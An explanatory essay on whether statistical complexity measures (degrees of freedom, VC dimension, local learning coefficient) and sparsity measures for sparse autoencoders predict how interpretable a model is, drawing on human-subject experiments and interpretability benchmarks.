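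Degrees of freedom worked well as a statistical measure of complexity. Gao and Jojic scored each network by its training error plus twice its degrees of freedom, and compared these scores with the results of cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a network on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The rank correlation was about 0.99 on all three data sets. When they replaced the degrees of freedom with the number of parameters, the correlation was negative on all three, between −0.67 and −0.95.

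A network can have more degrees of freedom than parameters. Zhou and Landsittel trained a network with 101 parameters on 200 cases whose outcomes were pure noise, again with a weak penalty. It had about 178 degrees of freedom. Two other methods of estimating the effective number of parameters gave 219 and 404 for the same set-up. Zhou and Landsittel think that the three methods agree only when the network describes the data adequately, and that the estimate from flipped outcomes is the most stable.

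None of these experiments measured whether anyone could follow how a network reaches a prediction, and the result on depth suggests that a network with fewer degrees of freedom could easily be harder to follow. Extra layers lowered the degrees of freedom for a given number of parameters, but they would give a person tracing a prediction by hand more intermediate steps to track.

### Rigid models nobody can read, and flexible ones people can

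An untrained deep network with a million random weights has zero degrees of freedom, because its predictions don't depend on any sale price and every covariance is therefore zero. It is also completely opaque. A similar case arises in practice when a lender buys a finished network and never retrains it. The network has zero degrees of freedom relative to the lender's records, however many it had relative to the vendor's.

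One-nearest-neighbour is the reverse case. It prices an apartment at whatever the most similar past apartment sold for. Each apartment in the training data is its own nearest neighbour (assuming no duplicates), so every fitted price equals the observed price. The matrix *H* is therefore the identity, and 5,000 past sales give 5,000 degrees of freedom, the same as pure memorization. Yet a broker can explain any prediction with a single example, such as that the model predicts $910,000 because the almost identical apartment upstairs sold for that amount.

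Averaging the ten most similar sales gives each apartment a weight of 1/10 in its own fitted price. That cuts the degrees of freedom to 500, but the broker now needs ten examples to explain a prediction. An example only helps a buyer who understands how the model measures similarity. People can follow the model one prediction at a time, but they probably can't grasp it as a whole, because nobody can keep 5,000 sales in mind.

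Another measure of flexibility, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, applies to a class of yes-or-no classifiers. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some classifier in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter, and it is infinite if the class can shatter sets of any size. The class of rules "yes above *t* square feet" has a VC dimension of 1 because it can give one apartment either label, but no value of *t* gives yes to the smaller of two apartments and no to the larger.

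The classifier sign(sin(*wx*)), which outputs yes when the sine is positive and no when it is negative, also has just one parameter, *w*, but its VC dimension is infinite. The points *x* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.01 are enough to show why.

| Wanted answer at 0.1 | Wanted answer at 0.01 | A value of *w* that works |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1π |
| No | Yes | 11π |
| Yes | No | 101π |
| No | No | 111π |

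The digits in front of π store the answers. The tens digit is 1 if the answer at 0.1 is no, and the hundreds digit does the same for 0.01. A third point at 0.001 would need only a thousands digit, and one can add points this way without limit.

A person with a calculator can still run this classifier in seconds, whatever the value of *w*, so it is about as simulatable as a model can be. It is less clear that anyone would *understand* it, since 111π has no meaning apart from the list of answers. It is therefore a weaker counterexample than nearest-neighbour, but it shows that a model can have unlimited flexibility and still be trivial to run.

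I think all these cases arise because degrees of freedom and VC dimension depend on what the model would have been with other data or other parameter values, whereas a reader sees only the finished model. Suppose three agents publish the same two-feature apartment formula. The first made it up, which gives zero degrees of freedom. The second fitted it by least squares, which gives three. The third tried every pair of features from a list of eight and kept the best, which probably gives more than three. The formula is equally easy to understand in every case.

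### Overfitting and trust

A defender of these measures could reply that people want transparency largely to know when to trust a model, and that flexibility bears directly on trust. By Efron's identity, if a model with three degrees of freedom is fitted to 100 past sales, its training error understates its average squared error on new prices by 2 × 3/100, or 6%, of the noise variance. With 50 degrees of freedom, the gap is 100%. A finite VC dimension similarly guarantees that, given enough training cases, a classifier's error on new cases will probably be close to its training error. This guarantee does not cover the sine classifier, whose VC dimension is infinite.

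This is a good reason to care about flexibility, but it doesn't make flexibility a measure of transparency. A bank could get the same reassurance about a sealed model by testing it on sales that the vendor didn't use for training, without learning anything about how the model works.

The reply is more convincing as a point about what readers will infer. In the two-observation example, the one-feature formula is easy to read, but it suggests that the other feature doesn't matter, when both matter equally. A high number of degrees of freedom is a useful warning against that mistake.

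### The local learning coefficient

A newer measure, the local learning coefficient, is an attempt to count the effective parameters of a single trained network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Similarly, in the pricing formula (*a* + *b*) × square feet, raising *a* by $10 and lowering *b* by $10 changes no price, so the data determine only the sum of *a* and *b*.

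The coefficient is defined by the region of weight settings near the trained weights where the loss (the error that training minimizes) is within a small tolerance *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of *ε*, and that power is the coefficient.

- If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc of area π*ε*, so the coefficient is 1.
- If the loss is (*a* + *b*)², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √*ε*, so the coefficient is 1/2.
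- If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the coefficient is only 1/4.

When the data determine all *d* weights, the coefficient is *d*/2, so twice the coefficient is a kind of parameter count. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the usual estimate of the coefficient for a quadratic loss as half of a sum with the same form as the ridge formula, with the curvatures of the loss in place of the squared singular values. With curvatures of 100, 10 and 1 and the equivalent of a penalty of 10, the estimate would be 0.75.

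For real networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by shifting the weights at random around their trained values, measuring how much the loss rises on average and rescaling the result. Lau and colleagues got accurate estimates for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true value is known from theory. They had no true value for an image classifier, so they only compared versions of it trained with different settings. The settings that gave better test accuracy also gave lower coefficients.

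Exact values of the learning coefficient are still scarce. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes them for models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for somewhat larger models. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that exact calculation at typical weight settings becomes infeasible as networks grow.

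Unlike the VC dimension, the coefficient describes one trained model. Unlike some older measures, it also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, such as a switch from dollars per square foot to dollars per square metre. It can distinguish between models with equal loss, and according to *Patterning* (2026), it determines which of them Bayesian learning will favour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a measure of effective local complexity.

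The best evidence that the learning coefficient measures something real in large models comes from compression. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia language models, which had up to 6.9 billion weights, more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher coefficients tolerated less rounding. The relationship was close to linear over much of training (*R*² = 0.98), although the fits leave out some stages. The researchers concede that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

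But a compressible model isn't necessarily understandable. A low coefficient implies that a computer could store the model in less space, but it doesn't give anyone a shorter version to read. A reader can spot and remove the redundancy in the formula with *a* and *b*, but someone who learns the coefficient of a 6.9-billion-weight model still has 6.9 billion weights to deal with. Even a very short description may not help much. A smoothed version of the sine classifier has one parameter, so its coefficient could never exceed 1/2.

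Ji and colleagues compared the coefficient with what a network's parts do. They studied how a Pythia model with about a billion weights closes nested brackets, and first found the components responsible by intervening on them, for example by switching them off. They then estimated a coefficient for each of the model's 144 components. On the bracket task, the ranking of components by coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by how much removing each one changed the predictions. On brackets in natural text, where they had not worked out the mechanism, the correlation was 0.16. They found that the standard sampling method moves each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. In their view, researchers cannot tell from such measurements alone which computation has changed, so they still have to intervene on a component to learn what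 it does.

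## Experiments on whether simpler models are easier to understand

If smaller models are easier to understand, people should perform better with them, for example by predicting the model's output more accurately, finishing sooner, or noticing when the model is wrong. Three groups of researchers have tested this, with about 5,700 participants in total. People generally took longer to work through larger models, and in some cases predicted their outputs less accurately. Model size had little consistent effect on how well people used a model to make their own estimates.

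### Apartment prices with two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 3,800 participants in four experiments. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so readers can tell which results the researchers predicted.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups used a version of the apartment model, which had either two or eight features and either visible or hidden coefficients. The fifth group had no model. To keep the two-feature and eight-feature models similar, the researchers gave both the same coefficients for bathrooms and square feet.

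Participants first studied ten apartments, seeing the model's price and the real sale price for each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what price the model would give, saw that price, and estimated what the apartment had sold for. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices best (p < 0.001). People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than those who saw none. They may have found eight multiplications too much work, whereas people who couldn't see the model could only judge by the ten examples. The number of features therefore mattered much more when people could see how the model used them.

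On the ten ordinary apartments, however, people with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5). The researchers designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But participants had good reason to follow the model, because copying its prices would have made them more accurate on average.

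Seeing the model's coefficients made people worse at correcting one of its two large errors, a price of $1,516,000 for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. All the groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, but people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't (p = 0.003).

The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula gave a price of $1,190,000. The four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far their estimates departed from the model's price (p = 0.379), though people who saw coefficients made worse estimates of the sale price. People without a model made better estimates for this apartment than people with one.

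New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans, which might have made participants reluctant to trust their own judgement, so for the second experiment the researchers divided the prices by ten and recruited 750 new people. The main results were the same. The visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, people followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.626), and people who saw coefficients corrected the three-bathroom error less (p < 0.001).

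In the first experiment, people's stated confidence in the model also didn't match how they used it. They reported more confidence in the prices of the visible two-feature model than in those of the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), but they departed from both models by the same amount. This is weak evidence against relying on what users say, because the difference in confidence was small, the researchers had not predicted it, and it was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.303).

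### Why visible coefficients made errors harder to catch

The third experiment tested whether a different measure would show people relying more on the simple model. Someone's final estimate may be close to the model's price only because their first guess was close already. The researchers therefore asked 1,000 new participants to estimate all twelve prices before they heard of any model, and then let them revise each estimate after seeing the model's price. They calculated the *weight of advice*:

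|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ is the revised one and *m* is the model's price. Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a model price of $900,000 and moves to $800,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again had similar influence (p = 0.205).

This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's errors (p = 0.847 for the apartment with three bathrooms). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the earlier effect disappeared.

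The first is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at every apartment without a model on the screen.

The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimates while looking at their own guesses of the price the model would predict. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the inflated price fairly accurately, which gave them a high anchor. Those whose model was hidden seem to have assumed that it would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and the lower anchor happened to help them. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

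The fourth experiment had 800 new participants and used only the two-feature model. It dropped the step where people guessed the model's price. Half the participants saw a red message on the unusual apartments, telling them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. One of these apartments was the three-bathroom one from before. The other was even more unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula gives a price of $1,140,000 for it.

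Without the message, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices on both apartments when they could see the coefficients (p < 0.001). With the message, showing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.996 for the first apartment and p = 0.101 for the second). The message also improved estimates overall.

I think this is good evidence that people were failing to notice something. The effect came back without the anchor, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. If the visible formula had instead made a bad price look justified, a reminder about the layout should not have removed the difference so completely on the first apartment. The evidence is weaker for the second apartment, since a p-value of 0.101 doesn't establish that the effect had gone. "Overload" seems too strong a word for a display with two coefficients and a constant. The formula may have distracted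 people just by giving them something else to look at.

The researchers suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases, ask them for an estimate before they see the model, or hide the coefficients until someone asks for them, though they did not test the last of these. They also point out that transparency helped them design the experiment. They could see that the formula put a very high value on extra bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment it would price badly. A visible formula can therefore help someone auditing a model even if it distracts someone using the model to price one apartment.

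These results may not hold in other settings. The participants were lay people, and their only task was pricing apartments in one neighbourhood. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it too crude to follow. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. This corrected for the overlap between total rooms and the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms, but participants may have taken it for a mistake.

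### Rule sets about aliens

Models can differ in size in ways other than feature count. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. They used rule sets, in which each line gives some conditions and what follows from them, and wrote the rules by hand so they could change one property while holding others steady.

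The rules described which foods the aliens like or which medicines they need. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens to rely on, and each question concerned a different alien. The food and medicine versions had the same logical structure, but the researchers meant the choice of medicine to feel riskier.

Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they used the rules to choose a suitable food or medicine. In verification questions, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether one change to the alien's circumstances would change the verdict on a recommendation.

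The researchers ran three experiments on each subject, for a total of six:

- The first varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each output (2 or 5).
- The second varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). A concept here is a combination of conditions that comes up more than once. For example, a rule set could define "bad weather" as "rainy or windy" and use that name in later lines, or write out "rainy or windy" each time.
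- The third varied how often the same condition appeared (2, 3, 4 or 5 times).

The researchers recruited 150 people for each experiment, or 900 in all, but analysed only 367. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions. The exclusions removed many people who were rushing through for the money, but also anyone who tried but found the rules too hard.

The researchers measured time only on correct answers. The estimates below are the extra seconds for each added unit.

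| What was added | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of a condition | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

New concepts had a significant effect for both recipes and medicines after a correction for the number of tests. The effects of lines and output terms are less certain, because the paper's text reports them as significant only for recipes, but its p-values suggest that they passed the correction only for medicines.

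These figures don't mean that a concept is six times as hard to understand as a line, because the two experiments added different kinds of work. In the experiment on concepts, participants had to use every concept to reach the answer, so a new one usually added a step to their reasoning. In the experiment on length, they could skip an extra line if it didn't apply, so it mostly gave them more to search through. This is close to the difference between the length of one path in a decision tree and the size of the whole tree.

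Lage and colleagues also expected that naming concepts would help, since a name makes the later rules shorter, but people were about 13 seconds slower on medicines and 8 seconds slower on recipes when the concepts had names. One reason may be that people had to find the definition on one line and then its use on another. The names were also new to them, and familiar ones might work differently. In a study by Schmid and colleagues that the paper cites, intermediate concepts that people recognized sometimes made simulation faster.

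None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But the researchers had excluded people who failed the practice questions and had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants could make up for a harder rule set by taking longer. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower. A doctor with two minutes to read a rule set might make more mistakes with a longer one.

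The type of question often mattered more than the size of the rule set. Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. Lengthening the rule set from two lines to ten added only about 8 or 9 seconds. A single size limit for "understandable" rule sets would be misleading because it would ignore what people need to do with them.

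Participants also rated how easy each explanation was to use. Their ratings largely followed the response times, with longer rule sets and those with more concepts rated as harder. This suggests that ratings might replace timing, but perhaps only for people like these participants. The researchers warn that they were paid workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner and so may have preferred whatever was quick. People with no financial reason to hurry may have different preferences.

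### Trees, logistic regression and neural networks

Slack and colleagues compared decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, another website for paid participants, and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked through one model of each kind, in random order. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two, three or five features, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject.

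Participants followed a diagram for the decision tree and filled in a worksheet for the other two models that took them through each multiplication and addition. They first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. The researchers then changed one number slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to redo them.

| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
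|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 717 of 930 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Answer after the change correct | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both correct | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Trees did clearly better than logistic regression and the neural network on every measure. On the first question, those two did not differ significantly, even though researchers usually class logistic regression as readable and neural networks as opaque.

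These percentages overstate how many people could simulate the models, because anyone guessing would be right half the time. If everyone who could not work out the first answer guessed at random, only about 54% of people simulated the tree correctly, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the neural network. These figures are rough, since a person who makes an arithmetic mistake isn't guessing at random, but they suggest that even a logistic regression with at most five features is too hard for most people to run by hand.

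On the second question, about the small change, people's answers about the neural network were not significantly better than chance, while their answers about logistic regression were. Many people could apparently carry out the network's arithmetic with a worksheet without learning enough to predict the effect of a small change. A correct simulation may therefore show only that someone can follow instructions. Part of the gap may also come from the extra work of redoing the network's several layers of sums without a worksheet, since logistic regression had only one.

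Slack and colleagues predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the number of operations increased. People did take longer, with some spending more than 30 minutes on a neural network, but mistakes clearly increased only for decision trees. The researchers still conclude that more operations make people less accurate, which seems too general for these results. The operation counts for logistic regressions and neural networks didn't overlap, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the networks were harder because they had more operations or because they were a different type of model.

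Two recent studies extend this work without repeating these experiments. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people on a model that adds up separate feature effects but lets each effect depend on conditions. They correctly answered 83.2% of the questions about a simple artificial example. The questions about this model always came first, and the rival model appeared on only one data set, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison between the two models.

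*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) builds on a different experiment, which tested whether people will use a model they know is imperfect. The 2025 study varies how much people can adjust a model's forecasts of bicycle rentals and whether they can see how the model works. One of its main outcomes is whether people choose to use the model at all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left that question open, but thought simple models might have an advantage because people find them appealing.

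### When people prefer larger models

Other studies suggest that a larger model can sometimes be better for its users. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who varied how completely explanations described a recommender system. More complete explanations helped people build accurate mental models of how the system worked. That makes sense if a short explanation leaves out something the system does, because people can't predict the effect of a factor they have never heard of.

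A 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson is weak evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, though Lage and colleagues cite it for that claim. People rated more complex models as less understandable on at least one of the survey's two data sets. As Slack and colleagues note, the survey measured how understandable people thought the models were, and people thought trees were more understandable than rules. It doesn't show how well anyone could use the models.

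Format can matter as well as size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared ways of presenting credit-scoring models, including decision tables, which lay out combinations of conditions in a grid. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them. But an earlier study of games by Subramanian and colleagues found that people preferred trees to tables. A table can take up more space than a tree that gives the same answers, but people may do better with the table simply because they can look up their case in it. These results therefore do not imply that adding conditions to a model would help.

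Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim address preference more directly in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). They distinguish whether people can follow a rule from its plausibility, meaning how likely people are to accept it. For example, a model that classifies every case as positive is extremely easy to follow but would hardly fit what anyone already knows.

Rules about the quality of life in cities illustrate the difference. People gave high ratings to the rule that a city is pleasant if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to the rule that a city is pleasant if musicians have made at least one record there and it has at least 22 companies or organisations. Anyone could apply either rule. The second has an extra condition, but it probably did badly because records and company counts seem to have little to do with a pleasant life.

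To study length separately from content, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim built 158 pairs of rules, each with a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Participants chose the more plausible rule in each pair and said how strongly they preferred it. The researchers told them they did not have to check whether the rules were correct.

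This is a sensible way to study what people find convincing, but it can't show which rule they understand better. Someone might choose a mushroom rule with five conditions because it sounds thorough, and then make more mistakes applying it than they would with a one-condition rule. The choice would still matter to a designer who wants people to accept a model. But Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues of clinical decision support, in which very detailed explanations increased trust and also led people to rely on the system too much.

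### Which counts predict which outcome

The three main studies measured different things, so the counts cannot be put in a single ranking. The table gives the best evidence for each count.

| Count | Time taken | Accuracy in working with the model | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in a linear model | Not compared | Two features were easier than eight when people could see the coefficients | No significant effect on how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments |
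| Lines in a rule set | About 1 second per line | No significant effect | People rated longer rule sets as harder to use |
| New concepts in a rule set | About 6 seconds per concept | No significant effect | People rated rule sets with more concepts as harder to use |
| Repeated conditions | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect on ratings |
| Operations | More operations took longer | Accuracy fell clearly for trees only | Not measured |

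Structural counts are most useful for predicting effort. A designer choosing between two versions of a rule set can reasonably expect the one with fewer steps to take less time. Reducing the steps needed for a single answer will probably help more than deleting repeated conditions, even though some methods for learning rule sets try to minimize repetition.

Feature counts are much less useful for predicting whether people will make good decisions. In each of the first three apartment experiments, the number of features had no significant effect on how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments. Whether people could see the coefficients had the clearest effect on whether they failed to correct a large error, and a feature count doesn't measure that. A bank that wants its staff to catch bad prices should therefore test whether they do, even if the model has few features.

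It is also unclear how far these results apply to larger models. The longest rule sets in these experiments had about ten lines, and the largest linear model had eight features. Slack and colleagues found that people consistently failed with the largest neural networks, and suggested that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But the only models that large in their study were neural networks, so the limit could differ for trees or linear models.

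## Sparsity and circuit size in large neural networks

Most of the models people worked through in those experiments would fit on a page. GPT-2 Small, one of the smallest language models that researchers still study, has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading them at one per second without a break would take almost four years.

Parameter count is a poor measure of transparency in models this large. Nobody could read through even 124 million parameters, so having seven billion doesn't make a model noticeably less transparent. The count also stays the same during training, so a network that writes fluent English has as many parameters as it did when its weights were random.

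Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, therefore count only the parts that are active when the model reads a particular word. Others count only the connections the model needs for a particular task. These counts are meant to reflect how much a person would have to look at, unlike the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data determine the weights.

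### Sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers (2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B), called an activation. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it may be high for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers, and does so by giving each concept a *direction*, a pattern across the whole list.

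A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic version, which works as follows:

1. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every direction in a learned dictionary: *h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*). The ReLU function turns negative strengths into zeros.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results: *x̂* = *Dh* + *c*. The columns of *D* are the directions.
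3. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimize ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most strengths to zero.

The *L0* of an SAE is the average number of directions with a nonzero strength per token. Raising *λ* generally lowers L0 but increases the reconstruction error, so researchers compare SAEs at similar values of L0. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

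For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The first version uses two directions with a total strength of 7, and the second uses one with a strength of 5, so the second has the smaller penalty. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for legal language, a person using the second version has one meaningful direction to read instead of two meaningless ones.

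Real SAEs usually have an L0 between 20 and 200 and a dictionary of thousands of directions or more. Researchers also check how well the language model performs when *x̂* replaces *x*. On this measure, called *loss recovered*, an SAE scores 1 if the model predicts the next token as well as it does with *x*, and 0 if it does no better than when *x* is replaced with zeros.

According to *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), researchers often use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability because they can build it into training. They can't do this with people's ratings, which take too long to collect and don't show which way to adjust the weights. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a low L0, meaning that few features are active at once, without helping us understand the model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error,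 because it could store a separate direction for every possible activation.

*Interpretability as Compression* proposes counting *description length* instead, and treats sparsity as a special case of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures the description length of an SAE's explanation as the number of bits needed to describe the strengths. This measure can rank SAEs differently from L0. For example, naming one direction out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, and naming one out of 4,096 takes 12. If each strength takes another 8 bits, an SAE with the larger dictionary and an L0 of 20 needs 20 × 24 = 480 bits per token. An SAE with the smaller dictionary and an L0 of 22 needs 22 × 20 = 440, so it has the shorter description even though it is less sparse.

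Description length also rules out the infinitely wide SAE, because identifying its one active direction would take infinitely many bits. It doesn't rule out a very large SAE, since identifying one direction out of a billion takes only 30 bits. But somebody would still have to learn what the billion directions mean, so a fair count would also have to include the dictionary.

### Feature absorption

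The sparsity penalty can also make the directions misleading. Suppose an SAE has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig". Every pig is a mammal, so both should be active on the word "pig". Training can reduce the penalty by adding the mammal direction to the pig direction and leaving "mammal" inactive for pigs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

If the two directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, the total strength on "pig" is 2. A single combined direction rebuilds the activation equally well with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that reconstruction stays perfect as absorption increases, while the sparsity penalty keeps falling, provided that the narrower concept sometimes occurs.

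As a result, the SAE with absorption gets a better sparsity score and an equally good reconstruction score, but it is harder to understand correctly. Someone who sees the mammal direction active on dogs, cows and whales will naturally label it "mammal" and then wrongly predict that it is active on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a direction for words beginning with S that might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

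### Whether better scores bring better results

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether sparsity and reconstruction predict anything useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and evaluated them on eight metrics, some of them close to practical tasks. One metric checks whether an SAE can be used to remove a language model's knowledge of biology without damaging its other knowledge. Another, RAVEL, checks whether an SAE can be used to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still recognizing that Parisians speak French.

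They found that better sparsity and reconstruction scores did not reliably lead to better results on other metrics. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow directions at nested levels. At the same L0, it reconstructed activations less accurately than two other designs, but it did best on five of the eight metrics when L0 was between about 40 and 200. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. No single L0 was best for every task.

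Some of this evidence now looks weaker. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark he had helped create, and concluded that researchers should stop using two. One, spurious correlation removal, checks whether switching off a few directions makes a classifier stop relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when identifying professions. When Chanin ran a version of it on artificial activations whose true directions he knew, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether different concepts use different directions. When this test switched off 50 or more directions, SAEs scored worse the longer they had been trained.

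Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on these tests. The other three were on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, which measures whether one or a few directions are enough to detect a concept. SAEBench's main conclusion therefore still has support, but from fewer tests than first appeared.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give more direct evidence, because they too knew the right answer. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 true directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others, as in real language models. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. All four had the same L0 and accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most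 common.

### Automated interpretability scores

A dictionary with 65,000 directions is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The model reads passages on which a direction is active and writes a short description, such as "words about farm animals". It then uses the description to predict which of a new set of passages will activate the direction. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the resulting automated interpretability score as

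(1/*M*) × Σ **1**[*ŷ*ₘ = *y*ₘ]

where *M* is the number of passages, *y*ₘ is 1 if the direction is active on passage *m* and 0 if it isn't, and *ŷ*ₘ is the prediction. The bracket counts 1 for each correct prediction, so 84 correct answers out of 100 give a score of 0.84. The test resembles forward simulation, but no person takes part, and the thing predicted is when one direction is active and not what the network will output.

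Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word. They sampled 100 directions from each SAE, had a version of Llama 3.1 describe them, and gave it a similar prediction test.

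On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. But on the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer networks, which Heap and colleagues cite, also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

Random networks can score highly because, even with random weights, a network starts from the same list of numbers every time it processes the word "pig", so an SAE can find a direction that is active on "pig" and nothing else. The description "the word *pig*" is then accurate and makes the direction's activity easy to predict. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation when they measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. Directions in random networks tended to be active on one or a few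 tokens, while in trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

A high automated interpretability score therefore shows that someone can describe when a direction is active, but not that the network learned the direction or uses it for anything interesting. Heap and colleagues argue that average scores of this kind can't establish that SAEs find something in trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing. They recommend that researchers routinely run the same tests on a random network for comparison.

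Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison by restricting the SAE and leaving the language model alone. They fixed parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But the restriction was sometimes loose. In one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could combine 0.8 units of its random direction with 0.6 units of a learned one. Such an SAE may have learned a good deal, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the metrics than those from a fully random network.

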